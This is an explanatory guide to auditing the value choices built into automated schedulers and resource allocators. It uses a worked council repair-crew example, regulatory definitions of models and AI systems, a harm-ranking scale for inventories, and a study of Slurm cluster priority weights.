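# Auditing the objectives of automated schedulers and allocators

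## How an optimizer's formula becomes policy

An optimizer is software that searches the permitted decisions for the one that scores best on a stated formula or learned score. Organizations use optimizers to allocate scarce resources, such as a repair crew's hours, beds on a ward or, in the United Kingdom, donor livers. The formula has to set how much one person's need counts against another's, because otherwise the software could not compare two plans. Often a programmer or a supplier decided this while building the system, and nobody with authority over the service ever reviewed the decision. A value audit examines an allocation rule and reports whose welfare and which outcomes it favors.

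*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes three parts of every optimization problem. The decision variables are the quantities the organization can set. The objective function is the formula the optimizer maximizes or minimizes. The constraints are conditions every permitted decision must meet, such as a limit on hours or a guaranteed minimum of service.

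### Two districts and one repair crew

A council repairs the homes it rents out, and it has 100 technician hours a day. District A has 80 repair jobs, each of which takes one hour. District B has 40 jobs, and each takes two hours because the technicians have to travel further. Doing everything would take 80 hours in A and another 80 in B, so 60 hours of work must wait. (The example looks at a single day and leaves aside any backlog.)

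The council's scheduling software maximizes the number of completed jobs. Write *a* for the jobs done in District A and *b* for the jobs done in District B. The problem is then:

maximize *a* + *b*, subject to *a* + 2*b* ≤ 100, 0 ≤ *a* ≤ 80 and 0 ≤ *b* ≤ 40.

An hour spent in A completes one job, and an hour spent in B completes half a job. The highest count therefore comes from sending technicians to A until A has no jobs left, which takes 80 hours. The remaining 20 hours are enough for 10 jobs in B. The total is 90 jobs, with all of A's work done and 25% of B's. No other plan does better. An eleventh job in B would need two more hours, those hours could only come from A, and the total would fall to 78 + 11 = 89. (One extra technician hour would add half a job, a figure known as the shadow price of the hours limit.)

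Nobody chose to disfavor District B. The formula does not mention districts, and B comes last only because its jobs take longer. But a manager who wanted B to wait could have written the same formula. Laufer and colleagues distinguish careless omissions of a value from deliberate ones and warn that an auditor cannot tell which occurred from the optimization model alone. The auditor also needs surrounding evidence, such as who wrote the formula and what they knew.

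The formula also contains implicit weights. A weight sets how much one outcome or person counts relative to another in the objective function, and here every job has a weight of 1. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that even uniform weights reflect a judgment about how value should be distributed. If the council gave each job in B a weight of 3, an hour there would score 1.5, compared with 1 in A, and the plan would put B first, with all 40 jobs there and 20 of the 80 in A.

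Suppose instead that councillors ask for at least 20 jobs a day in B. A programmer can write this as a constraint, *b* ≥ 20, and the optimizer will then return only plans that meet it. B would get exactly 20 jobs, since, as Laufer and colleagues observe, optimal solutions tend to lie on the boundary of a constraint. Or the programmer can write it as a penalty, which the objective function subtracts from a plan's score for breaking the rule. Suppose the penalty is half a point for every job short of 20. Moving one more job into B gains one job there, reduces the penalty by half a point and loses two jobs in A, for a net loss of half a point. The best-scoring plan therefore leaves B at 10. Only a penalty above one point per job would lift B to 20. The council's minutes might describe both the constraint and the penalty as "a minimum of 20 jobs".

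Some choices come before any formula. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) lists what a planner must settle at the start: which resource to provide, what the goals are, what information is available for targeting, and how large the program will be. In the repair case, the 100 hours are a budget decision that the optimizer takes as fixed.

### Prediction is a different job

People often use "the algorithm" for both an optimizer and a predictive model. A predictive model estimates something unknown, such as how long a repair will take or which boilers will fail this winter, but it does not assign technicians. An optimizer may use its estimates, and the two hours per job in District B could well come from a model trained on past visits. The two are easy to confuse because engineers also build predictive models by optimizing. For example, they fit a straight line to data by finding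 the slope and intercept with the smallest sum of squared errors. That procedure minimizes error in the estimates but does not determine who gets a technician.

Rosenfeld and Xu illustrate the gap with a school that has money to help some students pass an exit exam. The school trains a model on earlier programs to predict which students the help will work for, then uses the predictions to admit new students. Better accuracy would raise the number of successes, but it would not settle who ought to receive the help or take into account how much each student gains from passing. An organization that tests only the accuracy of its forecasts therefore has not yet examined its allocation. In the repair example, every number is correct and B still gets a quarter of its jobs done.

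### Stating the goal

Planners have not always written down a goal for a machine to maximize. In 1946 George Dantzig was mathematical adviser to the comptroller of the US Air Force, and colleagues challenged him to mechanize the planning of deployment, training and supply. Dantzig (1981), in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, recalled that his first model had no objective function, because practical planners had no means of using one. Assigning 70 men to 70 jobs allows more than 10<sup>100</sup> arrangements, far too many to compare, so those in charge issued ground rules that narrowed the choices. By mid-1947 Dantzig had decided that the objective must be explicit. The result was linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The repair problem is a linear program small enough to solve by hand. Cottle (2024),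 in *George B. Dantzig*, corrects the usual story by noting that Dantzig brought the objective function into military planning but did not invent it.

Dantzig complained that people came to mistake ground rules for goals. He wrote that a commander asked for his goal would say it was to win the war, but when pressed, a Navy man would want battleships and an Air Force general would want bombers. An explicit objective was supposed to end this confusion, but it does so only if the formula states the real goal. Like battleships, "completed jobs" are only a means, since the council presumably wants its tenants to live in sound homes.

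Public bodies may also have good reasons for leaving goals vague. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* observes that machine learning needs a precisely specified objective, while politics often works by leaving conflicting aims unspecified. A council can promise fast repairs and equal service for years without ranking one above the other, but before its scheduler can run, someone has to give it a formula that weighs the two.

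### From the front desk to the design office

Political scientists call the front-line officials who decide individual cases street-level bureaucrats. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces what happened to such officials in two large Dutch operations, student grants and traffic fines. Grant officers once judged for themselves whether a student was gifted and poor enough, and how much to award. In the mid-1960s computers began to store files and print decisions. Each automated step required staff to standardize the step before it, and by the early 1980s officers could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. A 1986 law then fixed the assessment in detail, and after that a person looked at a case only if the student objected.

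The discretion moved to the people who designed the systems. Designers and legal policy staff had to choose definitions for vague terms and turn legislation into decision trees. These choices affected applicants. The student finance software, for example, contained one reading of the travel expenses rules that an administrative court later refused to accept. Bovens and Zouridis asked, "Who checks the developers and their systems?" They found that ministers and managers had approved the changes in regulation and the spending on computers, but that no explicit debate on the transformation had taken place.

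Their cases involved if-then rules, which at least state the result for each type of applicant. An optimizer's designers specify the result less directly. Nobody wrote "District B gets 25%" anywhere in the council's software. That figure follows from the formula, the day's jobs, the travel times and the hours available, so it changes from day to day.

### Routes to policy drift

Policy drift occurs when who gets what changes without any accountable person deciding it, whether or not the code changed. (Political scientists use the term more narrowly, for rules that stay formally the same while their effects shift with circumstances.) Drift can happen in several ways, and one system can go through all of them.

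The simplest way for an optimizer's formula to become policy is for nobody to change the default settings. Suppose a supplier ships a scheduler with "maximize completed jobs" already selected and every weight set to 1. If a council installs it unchanged, a choice the supplier made for customers in general becomes that council's housing policy. Equal weights are easy to overlook because they do not look like a choice. Designers of predictive models do something similar when, as Laufer and colleagues note, they pick a measure of error mainly because it is easy to compute with.

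Convenient data can have the same effect. The council's work-order system counts closed jobs, so the formula uses them as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome the council wants. The formula then gives fixing a dripping tap the same value as fixing a broken boiler. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, studied the Dutch systems for child benefit and income tax and found that agencies reused data from one another's processes even without shared definitions, if the data meant roughly the same thing. The receiving agency usually did not check the substance of the data.

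Organizations also find new uses for their tools and the results they produce. In the Dutch tax system, the computer's decision on a tax return establishes the person's official income, which is recorded in a national database. Other public bodies use that figure to help determine who receives means-tested support. Similarly, the council might buy its scheduler for routine repairs and later add heating failures without reconsidering the formula. An order of service that was tolerable for dripping taps would then apply to homes without heat in January.

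In many offices staff can override the software, and managers may count on them to catch bad results. That safeguard can weaken without anyone deciding to remove it. The Dutch grant officers were still formally responsible for every application when in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's answer. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research on expert systems which found that most errors occurred where the software supported only part of the decision, because civil servants relied on it too heavily.

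A low override rate is hard to interpret, though. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has a limited number of overrides to use over a fixed period. Her best strategy is to override only when the gain exceeds the value of saving the override for a later case, so she will let some decisions stand that she thinks are wrong. The paper's records from homelessness services in St. Louis fit this model in one respect. Caseworkers overrode the usual assignment toward a type of housing more often when recent departures had freed places in it, and less often when it was congested. So if the council's dispatchers stop sending extra vans to District B, they may have come to agree with the schedule, or they may have no vans to spare.

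Finally, conditions can change while the code stays the same. Suppose the council once had 160 technician hours a day, enough for every job in both districts. The formula did no harm then, so nobody had reason to question it. The table shows what the same formula does as the hours fall.

| Technician hours | Share of A's jobs done | Share of B's jobs done | A's rate relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
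| 160 | 100% | 100% | equal |
| 120 | 100% | 50% | 2 times |
| 100 | 100% | 25% | 4 times |
| 90 | 100% | 12.5% | 8 times |
| 84 | 100% | 5% | 20 times |

The entire cut falls on District B. Whoever reduced the hours was making a budget decision, but the formula determined how the cut was divided between the districts. Growth in A's demand would also take hours from B. With 100 hours available, 20 more jobs a day in A would leave B with none.

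Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analyze this pattern mathematically for public services that work down a strict priority list until resources run out. Maximizing completed jobs creates such a list, with the quickest jobs at the top, even though the council never drew one up. Moon and Guha show that the absolute gap between two groups changes steadily with the budget, while the ratio can change sharply when one group receives almost nothing. If 40% of one group and 1% of another get help, the gap is 39 percentage points and the ratio is 40 to 1. If each group then gets one more percentage point, the gap is still 39 but the ratio drops to about 20 to 1, a change that a manager tracking only the gap would miss.

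They also apply the model to shelter counts from a large North American city, assuming that families get permanent housing before single adults. If there were housing for 5% of the shelter population, refugee claimants would have about a 5.5% chance of getting it and everyone else about 4.4%, a relative advantage of 26%. The rule doesn't mention refugees, and the advantage comes from the different mix of families and single adults in the two groups. Splitting the housing by fixed weights, 0.7 for families and 0.3 for single adults, would reduce the advantage to 13%. These calculations come from a deliberately simple model, and the city did not necessarily allocate housing in either of these ways, but they show how a rule based on one characteristic can favor a group defined by another.

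### What people could see before

The human discretion that software replaced also had serious faults, and they were harder to find. Dutch grant officers sometimes awarded a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Bovens and Zouridis grant that an expert system "will not look out the window" in this way, and Zouridis and colleagues credit the later systems with faster processing and removing individual officials' prejudices from the allocation of benefits.

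Even well-meant discretion can be opaque. In St. Louis, Pokharel and colleagues had to reconstruct the caseworkers' usual rule statistically from past assignments before they could tell which decisions departed from it. They found that departures peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. As they acknowledge, staffing and intake schedules might explain this, so it does not prove that a household's chances depended on the day it arrived. No policy mentioned the pattern, so an outsider could not have learned of it by asking to see the policy.

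A written formula can be scrutinized in a way that habits cannot. Anyone who has the council's objective function and the travel times can work out on paper, before the first van leaves, that B will come last. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, argue that having to make objectives explicit may expose previously implicit trade-offs. The method itself does not favor quick jobs over distant tenants. In *The Cult of Optimization*, an essay in The Ideas Letter that is mostly critical of the spread of optimization, Phil Tinline accepts that planners could set strict limits on inequality and tolerate a loss of efficiency in return.

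All of this depends on someone being able to find the formula. In the Netherlands, computers made 77% of child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million annual tax returns. Zouridis and colleagues found the content of the decision rules "virtually untraceable". The software had been added to for many years, and even the agencies' IT experts could not separate the rules from the administrative process around them.

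## Finding the optimizers and ranking them by consequence

An auditor can't read a formula until someone knows that the software containing it exists. Some organizations already keep a register that should help, such as a bank's inventory of models or a public body's list of AI systems. But regulators mostly defined what belongs in these registers with forecasts and machine learning in mind, so the council's scheduler could easily be left out.

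### Why existing registers miss optimizers

Banks have the most developed rules. In April 2026 US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, or financial theories" to input data and produces "quantitative estimates". The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as that in a spreadsheet, and deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind its design or use. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are new and changing quickly. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they do not enforce it.

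Suppose a bank used the council's formula to decide which customer complaints its staff handle first. On a narrow reading, that software is not a model. It returns a plan rather than an estimate, and the plan is always the same for the same inputs. It also relies on mathematical theory, which is not on the regulators' list.

A wider reading is also possible. Deterministic software is excluded only if no economic theory underpins it, and dividing scarce hours between competing uses is a central problem of economics. The software also produces numbers that look like estimates, such as the 90 jobs staff would complete or the half a job an extra hour would add. A statistical component that supplied the handling times might well count as a model by itself.

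The narrow reading fits the wording slightly better, because a plan is not naturally an "estimate". A manager who already has many models to document also has little reason to read the word more broadly. Even the wide reading would achieve little, because the Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. In the repair example, the work takes 100 technician hours whether District A or District B is served first, so the wage bill is the same and a test of financial harm would hardly distinguish the two plans. The guidance does expect banks to choose suitable controls for tools it does not cover, so a bank cannot treat the exclusion as permission to ignore a scheduler.

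The UK definition is broader. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, a model may rest on mathematical theories and its output may be qualitative, which fits a linear program. But SS1/23 also describes model outputs as estimates, forecasts, predictions or projections, so it is again doubtful whether a plan counts. Under SS1/23, firms should also consider applying the relevant controls to deterministic methods that are not models but are complex and have a material bearing on business decisions. A scheduler simple enough to solve by hand might not count as complex. The accounting firm PwC noted that the regulator kept its definition, including the treatment of deterministic methods, despite feedback on the draft.

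Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), defines a model most broadly. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect in May 2027, covers theoretical, empirical or judgmental assumptions and statistical techniques that process input data to generate results. According to the law firm DWW, the previous version covered only models that generate quantitative estimates. In the accompanying letter, OSFI explained that it had left the definition "intentionally broad" after institutions asked for a narrower one. The council's scheduler would count as a model but could still be left out of the inventory, which has to include only models whose risk is more than negligible. OSFI defines that risk as adverse financial impact, which it extends to operational and reputational consequences, so a tool that keeps some customers waiting without consequences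 for the institution could be left out.

Registers of AI systems have a different problem, because it can be unclear whether an optimizer counts as an AI system. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer, from its inputs, how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) includes "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make this possible. But it excludes systems that improve, speed up or approximate traditional optimization methods, as long as they change computational performance and not how the system makes decisions. The exclusion appears to cover tools that help an optimizer run faster, not an optimizer that decides whose boiler gets fixed. Yet one of the Commission's examples of an excluded system is a satellite system that predicts traffic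 and allocates power and bandwidth, which are scarce resources.

The Commission also suggests that many years of established use may indicate "basic data processing". Linear programming is old enough that this could exclude the council's scheduler. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects that a method's age should be irrelevant. It also argues that logistic regression, an old technique that the Commission mentions in the exclusion, stays within the Act when an agency uses it to make decisions about people. The same argument would keep the council's scheduler in scope. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says that no automatic determination is possible, so a public body cannot determine whether its scheduler is covered by looking up "optimization" in them.

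All these definitions depend partly on technique, which is a poor guide to who gets what. If the council replaced its linear program with a rule that sorts jobs by hours needed and does the shortest first, technicians would still complete 80 jobs in A and 10 in B. But the Commission treats sorting records in a database as basic data processing, so the replacement would probably fall outside the AI Act even if the original fell inside it. An inventory for a value audit should therefore cover any tool that chooses or ranks who gets a limited resource, how much they get, or when. It should also include tools that only make recommendations, because staff may follow them almost every time.

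### Where to look

It is easier to start from the queues than from a list of software. The person compiling the inventory asks each service what people wait for or go without, and then what staff look at when they decide who is next. The answers usually lead to one of these:

- Rostering software, which assigns night shifts, weekends and leave.
- Routing and dispatch software, which sets the order of visits and determines which calls wait.
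- Appointment software, which may offer the early slots to some people and overbook others.
- Queue software in call centers and casework offices, which picks the next caller or file.
- Schedulers for shared computing clusters, which often rank researchers' jobs by a weighted score of waiting time, job size and past use.
- Spreadsheets, where the formula may be a points column, a saved sort order or Excel's Solver add-in.
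- Vendor products bought for another purpose, such as a housing records system with an "auto-assign" button.

Staff will not mention every optimizer, so auditors should also search contracts, subscriptions and code. In code, optimization libraries are a good sign, as are variables called "priority", "weight", "cost" or "penalty". Vendors may avoid the word "optimize" and advertise "smart scheduling" instead. A third check is to trace a few recent cases, including some with long waits, from the first request to the final result, noting every tool that moved each case forward or held it back.

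OSFI expects institutions to repeat their survey periodically and keep the inventory current. Spreadsheets need particular attention. When institutions asked for lighter treatment of models that run only occasionally, OSFI refused and warned that a model outside the normal production systems may carry more risk than expected, because the usual controls do not apply to it. A planner's monthly spreadsheet is a typical example, because one person can change a weight without anyone else knowing.

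### What to record

OSFI asks for six basic details about every model an institution identifies: an identifier, a name and description, a risk rating, the owner, the developer, and whether the model came from inside the institution or a vendor. Models in the full inventory also need details such as data sources, approved uses, limitations and review dates. No field is specifically for what the model maximizes. An inventory of optimizers needs that field and several others that a bank would not think to include. The table shows a completed entry for the repair scheduler.

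| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scarce thing | 100 technician hours a day |
| Who competes for it | Council tenants in Districts A and B |
| What the tool maximizes | Number of completed jobs, each counting 1 |
| Limits and guaranteed minimums | Hours available; no minimum for either district |
| Who chose the formula and who approved it | Supplier's default; no record of approval |
| Inputs and their sources | Open jobs from the work-order system; travel times from past visits |
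| Tools before and after it | Telephone queue; route planner |
| Intended use and actual use | Routine repairs in both cases; managers want to add heating failures |
| Who can override it, and with what | Dispatchers, who rarely have a spare van |
| Supplier and version | Module in the supplier's housing system; current release |
| Owner | Head of housing repairs |
| Score and next review | 12 out of 15; review before heating work begins or if hours fall |

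The comparison of intended and actual use comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which asks banks to record both. If nobody knows the answer to a question, the entry should be "unknown". A register in which half the objectives are unknown is still useful, because the auditor can see from it where to start.

Every entry needs an owner. OSFI allows a unit to own a model, whereas the Prudential Regulation Authority describes the owner as the individual accountable for the model's development, implementation and use. That person must also keep the inventory entry accurate. Individual ownership suits a value audit better. The owner should run the service and have the authority to change the formula or stop using the tool. In the council, that is the head of housing repairs. The IT department can say which version is running, and the supplier can explain the settings, but neither is accountable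 to tenants for how long they wait.

### Ranking by harm to people

A large organization may find hundreds of such tools, too many to examine each one closely. The Federal Reserve ranks models by materiality, which depends on purpose and exposure. Purpose means what the model is for and how important that use is, so a model that manages a bank's financial risks ranks above one that does not. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, which the bank might measure by the size of the portfolio involved.

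Purpose and exposure also apply to non-financial harm. To assess purpose, the organization can ask how badly losing out harms a person and whether anyone can repair the harm afterwards. Exposure depends on how many people are affected, how scarce the resource is, and whether anyone can override the result.

Bank regulators have already moved some way in this direction. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts the number of customers among its measures of materiality, and OSFI includes effects on customers in its risk ratings. The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, goes further in a framework for examiners that addresses the generative and agentic AI missing from SR 26-2. It suggests that banks classify tools by the consequences of failure and not by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, for example, could be riskier than an advanced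 model that only helps to draft internal documents. The factors in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, include reversibility, customer impact and dependence on other systems. ("Super intelligence" is the framework's term for what most people call AI.)

A workable scale gives each factor one to three points:

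| Factor | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected in a year | Fewer than 100 | 100 to 5,000 | More than 5,000 |
| Severity for those who lose out | Inconvenience | Lost money, comfort or working time | Danger to health, safety, liberty or home |
| Reversibility | A quick fix restores their position | A later fix leaves some loss | Nothing restores it |
| Scarcity | Nearly everyone is served on time | Some people wait | At least one group mostly waits |
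| Override | Staff have the authority and the means | Staff have the authority but rarely the means | Nobody can change the result in time |

A total of 11 or more puts a tool in the top tier, 8 to 10 in the middle and 7 or less at the bottom. The cut-offs are arbitrary, and an organization should adjust them to the number of audits it can carry out.

A tool that assigns meeting rooms to the council's 600 office staff so as to leave the fewest seats empty would rank below the repair scheduler in consequence. It is a true optimizer, and its mathematical problem may be harder, since there are about 479 million ways to put 12 meetings in 12 rooms. But a bad result means a cramped meeting, and anyone can swap rooms.

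| Tool | People | Severity | Reversibility | Scarcity | Override | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting rooms | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Repair crew, routine jobs | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Repair crew with heating failures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 14 |

The repair scheduler gets three points for scarcity because 30 of District B's 40 jobs go undone each day. If the council still had 160 technician hours, the scheduler would get one point for scarcity and a total of 10, which is in the middle tier. A budget cut can therefore move a tool into the top tier without a change to its software. The Federal Reserve suggests that banks watch for conditions that would make their immaterial models material, and the same practice suits the bottom tier here. The meeting-room tool needs only a short entry and a note to score it again if the council starts using those rooms for benefit interviews.

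Adding up points can rank a dangerous tool too low. Suppose a tool assigns a handful of emergency flats to people fleeing violence. It gets one point each for affecting fewer than 100 people a year, usually having a flat free, and allowing a duty officer to overrule it, and three each for severity and reversibility. Its total of 9 puts it below the routine repair scheduler, although a mistake could lead to someone's death. The scale therefore needs a rule that any tool with three points for both severity and reversibility goes into the top tier, regardless of its total. A senior person should approve the ranking because it is itself a small objective function.

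Owners also have a reason to score their optimizers low, since a high score brings more work. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects someone independent to reassess each model's tier, and an inventory of optimizers needs the same check.

### How inventories fail

If the definition is too narrow, the inventory will look complete because nothing in it points to what is missing. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found the credit union regulator's guidance too limited in scope and recommended extending it to a broader variety of models. A very broad definition creates more work, however. Institutions told OSFI that they might have hundreds of models and that validating them all would be onerous. A broad definition is still the better choice, with short entries for bottom-tier models to limit the work.

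Vendor tools get left out of the inventory because the organization did not build them and nobody thinks of them as its own. A new ranking feature may also arrive in a routine update that no one reviews. Some vendors refuse to disclose their formulas. OSFI declined to make any allowance for vendors unwilling to share documentation and left institutions to obtain what they need. A tool with a secret formula still belongs in the inventory, and the council can score it without seeing its code because all five factors in the scale concern the service and the people who use it.

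Failures are hardest to spot when several small tools together determine one person's service. The Federal Reserve asks banks to assess risk in aggregate as well as model by model, because models can feed one another or share the same faulty data. Suppose 50 tenants in District B need a repair one day. The telephone system answers the calls it expects to be shortest first, and 10 of the tenants give up waiting. The other 40 requests reach the scheduler, which sends technicians to 10 of them. The route planner then drops 2 of those visits because they are the furthest away. Only 8 of the 50 tenants, or 16%, get a repair, while the scheduler's records show visits for 10 of 40 requests, or 25%.

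The telephone system and the route planner each let through four in five requests, so the council might rank both low. Repairing the telephone system alone would not help, because the scheduler would receive 50 requests from B instead of 40 and still send technicians to only 10. The council can discover this only by reading the entries together, which is why each entry records the tools that come before and after the one it describes. Besides the three entries, the council should score the whole route from phone call to repair and give that route a single owner.

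## Reading the values written into the code and settings

With the repair scheduler in its inventory, the council can find out what the software favors. The evidence is usually spread over several places: the objective function, a configuration file, the supplier's settings screen, even the order in which a database returns its records. An auditor who has all of these can read the values directly. (Without the code, the auditor would have to infer them from past decisions.)

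### Options and units

The software can only choose plans that its designers let it represent. Suppose each job in District B takes two hours because technicians drive out from the depot every time. If a technician could stay in B between jobs, each one might take an hour and a quarter, and the 20 hours left over from District A would be enough for 16 jobs in B instead of 10. But if the program cannot represent a technician staying in B, no choice of weights will produce that plan. The output won't show that this option is missing, so the auditor should ask dispatchers and technicians what else they could do with the hours.

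The unit a formula counts matters as much as its weights. The council's formula counts jobs. If it counted technician hours worked instead, every plan that used all 100 hours would score 100, including one that finished B's 40 jobs and only 20 of A's. One job in B would then count as much as two in A, even though every weight in the settings would still be 1.

Another weakness of a formula that adds unlike things is that its results depend on the units used. Suppose it gives one point for each completed job and deducts one for each day a tenant has waited. If a programmer later changes the waiting field from days to hours, waiting will count 24 times as much, even though the weights are the same.

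### Turning weights into exchange rates

The weights in a formula matter only relative to each other, because doubling all of them leaves the best plan unchanged. Dividing one weight by another gives an exchange rate. If a job in B has a weight of 3 and a job in A has a weight of 1, one job in B counts as much as three in A. A manager can judge whether she would leave three homes in A unrepaired to fix one in B. If the formula penalizes lateness instead, the same division shows how many late jobs in A count as much as one late job in B.

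The method also works for tools that rank cases by points. If each day of waiting adds 10 points and being over 75 adds 50, then being over 75 counts as much as five days of waiting.

The manager also needs to know how many repairs in A are given up for each one in B. A job in B takes as many hours as two jobs in A, so the optimizer favors B when its exchange rate is above 2 and A when the rate is below 2. Rates of 2.5 and 3 therefore give the same plan, and there is no need to debate which to use. But raising the rate from 1.9 to 2.1 would take 60 repairs a day from A and give 30 to B.

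An exchange rate can also mix up two kinds of claim. The welfare formula that Rosenfeld and Xu use multiplies how much each person gains from a policy by a weight that the planner chooses. Programmers often merge these two numbers into one. A weight of 3 for B might mean that faults there are three times as serious, which an inspector could check, or that the council owes B's tenants more after years of neglect, which is a moral judgment. The auditor should find out which was intended, because evidence about the faults would not justify a weight based on what the council owes.

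### Three ways to write a minimum

Whether the councillors' minimum of 20 jobs a day in B holds depends on how the rule is written. If it is written as a penalty, it holds only when the penalty for each job short of 20 is greater than the value of one completed job. With a penalty of *p*, the exchange rate is 1 + *p* jobs in A for each job in B below the target, and this has to exceed the two jobs in A that the job in B displaces. When *p* is exactly 1, all plans with between 10 and 20 jobs in B tie with a score of 80.

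On an ordinary day, a penalty of 1.5, a penalty of 1,000 and a hard constraint all produce the same schedule. The constraint acts as an unlimited weight, since no number of repairs in A can make up for one missing repair in B. A programmer could also rank the goals, so that the software first gets as close as it can to 20 jobs in B and then maximizes the total. Ranking also gives the first goal unlimited weight, but unlike a hard constraint, it still produces a plan when the target can't be met.

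The versions come apart when conditions change. Suppose snow slows the journeys to B:

| Hours per job in B | Penalty of 1.5 | Hard constraint | Ranked goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 in A, 20 in B | 60 in A, 20 in B | 60 in A, 20 in B |
| 4 | 80 in A, 5 in B | 20 in A, 20 in B | 20 in A, 20 in B |
| 6 | 80 in A, 3 in B | No plan | 4 in A, 16 in B |

At four hours a job, the hard constraint gives B 15 more repairs and A 60 fewer. At six hours, meeting the target would take 120 hours, so the solver reports that no plan exists and somebody has to relax the rule that morning, probably in a hurry. None of these columns is obviously right, but the councillors who asked for a minimum probably never considered snow, and the programmer's choice decided what would happen.

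### Horizon, ties and stopping early

A time horizon is how far ahead the software plans. A leak that takes an hour to fix today might take three hours next week, after the ceiling has come down. A scheduler that plans one day at a time gives no weight to the two extra hours or the damage to the tenant's ceiling.

Ties raise a different problem. Under the council's original formula, technicians go to 10 of B's 40 jobs. The model treats those 40 as identical, so all of the about 848 million ways to choose 10 of them score the same. The choice often depends on the order of the list. If the software works through the jobs by date reported, the tenants who have waited longest get a repair. If it sorts them by street name, Abbey Road always comes ahead of Windmill Lane. A random draw would give each tenant a one in four chance.

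The sort order alone decides which of those 40 households get repairs, though staff rarely think of it as a policy. The outcome can also change by accident, because an upgraded solver may return a different one of several equally good plans. The auditor can test whether the list order affects the outcome by shuffling the list, running the scheduler again and checking whether different tenants get repairs.

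Large problems can take hours to solve exactly, so staff often let a solver stop once its best plan is provably within a set tolerance, such as 5%, of the best possible. The council's best plan completes 90 jobs, so a solver with that tolerance could stop at 86. Those 86 jobs could be 80 in A and 6 in B, or 72 in A and 14 in B. A manager who accepts a 5% loss in the total has therefore also unknowingly accepted that the number of jobs completed in B could differ by more than a factor of two, depending on which plan the solver returns.

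### Priority weights on shared computers

*FAIR-Compute*, a UK study by Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026), examined how shared computing clusters divide their time among researchers. Many clusters run Slurm, a program that ranks waiting jobs by a weighted score. The score rises with the time a job has waited ("age") and depends on its service tier ("quality of service") and its size. It falls if the user has recently used a lot of the machine ("fairshare"). Administrators set the weights, which users cannot change.

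No UK operator could release its job records on workable terms during the project, so the team used public records from Anvil, a Slurm cluster at Purdue University in the United States. Under every rule the team tried, jobs used about 25% of Anvil's capacity and waited two to five minutes on average. Weights have little effect without a queue, just as the council's formula did no harm when 160 technician hours were available.

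The team therefore generated artificial workloads with a similar mix of jobs and much more competition. A search algorithm then varied the weights on age, fairshare, job size and quality of service, and the team scored the results on a window of 7,000 jobs. No combination was best on every measure. Three of them show the choice:

| Weights that did best on | Capacity in use | Average wait | Average slowdown | Gap between accounts |
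|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity and account gap | 87.4% | 380 minutes | 13.3 | 552 |
| Waiting time | 87.1% | 342 minutes | 8.6 | 565 |
| Slowdown | 86.5% | 355 minutes | 8.2 | 562 |

Slowdown is the time from submission to completion divided by the running time, so a one-hour job that finishes ten hours after submission has a slowdown of 10. The last column is the difference in slowdown between the worst-served and best-served accounts.

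Moving from the first of those rows to the second leaves another 0.3% of the machine idle, about 115 of its 38,400 processor cores, and cuts the average wait by 37 minutes. It also slightly widens the gap between accounts. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the cluster is for, which can't be determined from the software. This is why Zachariadis and colleagues call the weights policy levers. They recommend that operators keep their existing schedulers and that the national computing program publish a guide matching common aims to weight settings, at an estimated cost of £45,000.

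The figures are rough because each comes from a single simulated window rather than an average over repeated runs, so the smaller differences may not hold up on real workloads. Other searches in the same report, each with only one aim, show how easily a poor setting can look like a trade-off. The search for the highest use of capacity found weights that gave 91.4% use and an average wait of 1,059 minutes. The search for the lowest slowdown found weights that did better on both counts, with 91.9% use and an average wait of 961 minutes. The first search had missed a better setting, so the longer waits were not needed to keep the machine busy. When a supplier says that fairer weights would reduce efficiency, an auditor should check whether the supplier has also missed a better setting.

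The report also contains an example of a stopping tolerance. The team compared simple rules with a solver that knew every job in advance but stopped slightly short of a proven best schedule. The solver's average wait was 83.5 minutes, against 81.1 for a rule that ranked jobs by size, partly because the solver was minimizing a weighted measure of delay rather than the plain average. Its early stop and its different objective are both reasons not to treat its schedule as the best possible on every measure.

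A value can also be left out of a formula, which gives it a weight of zero. In a simulation of 500 jobs with deadlines, serving jobs in order of arrival finished 341 on time, while the solver finished all 500. The solver's average wait was almost twice as long, so an operator watching only waits would have preferred the schedule that missed more deadlines. The team suggests that ignoring scientific value can waste much of it. But adding priority for deadlines or value still left about 340 jobs finished on time. That conclusion therefore needs care, since much of the solver's advantage probably came from knowing about future jobs.

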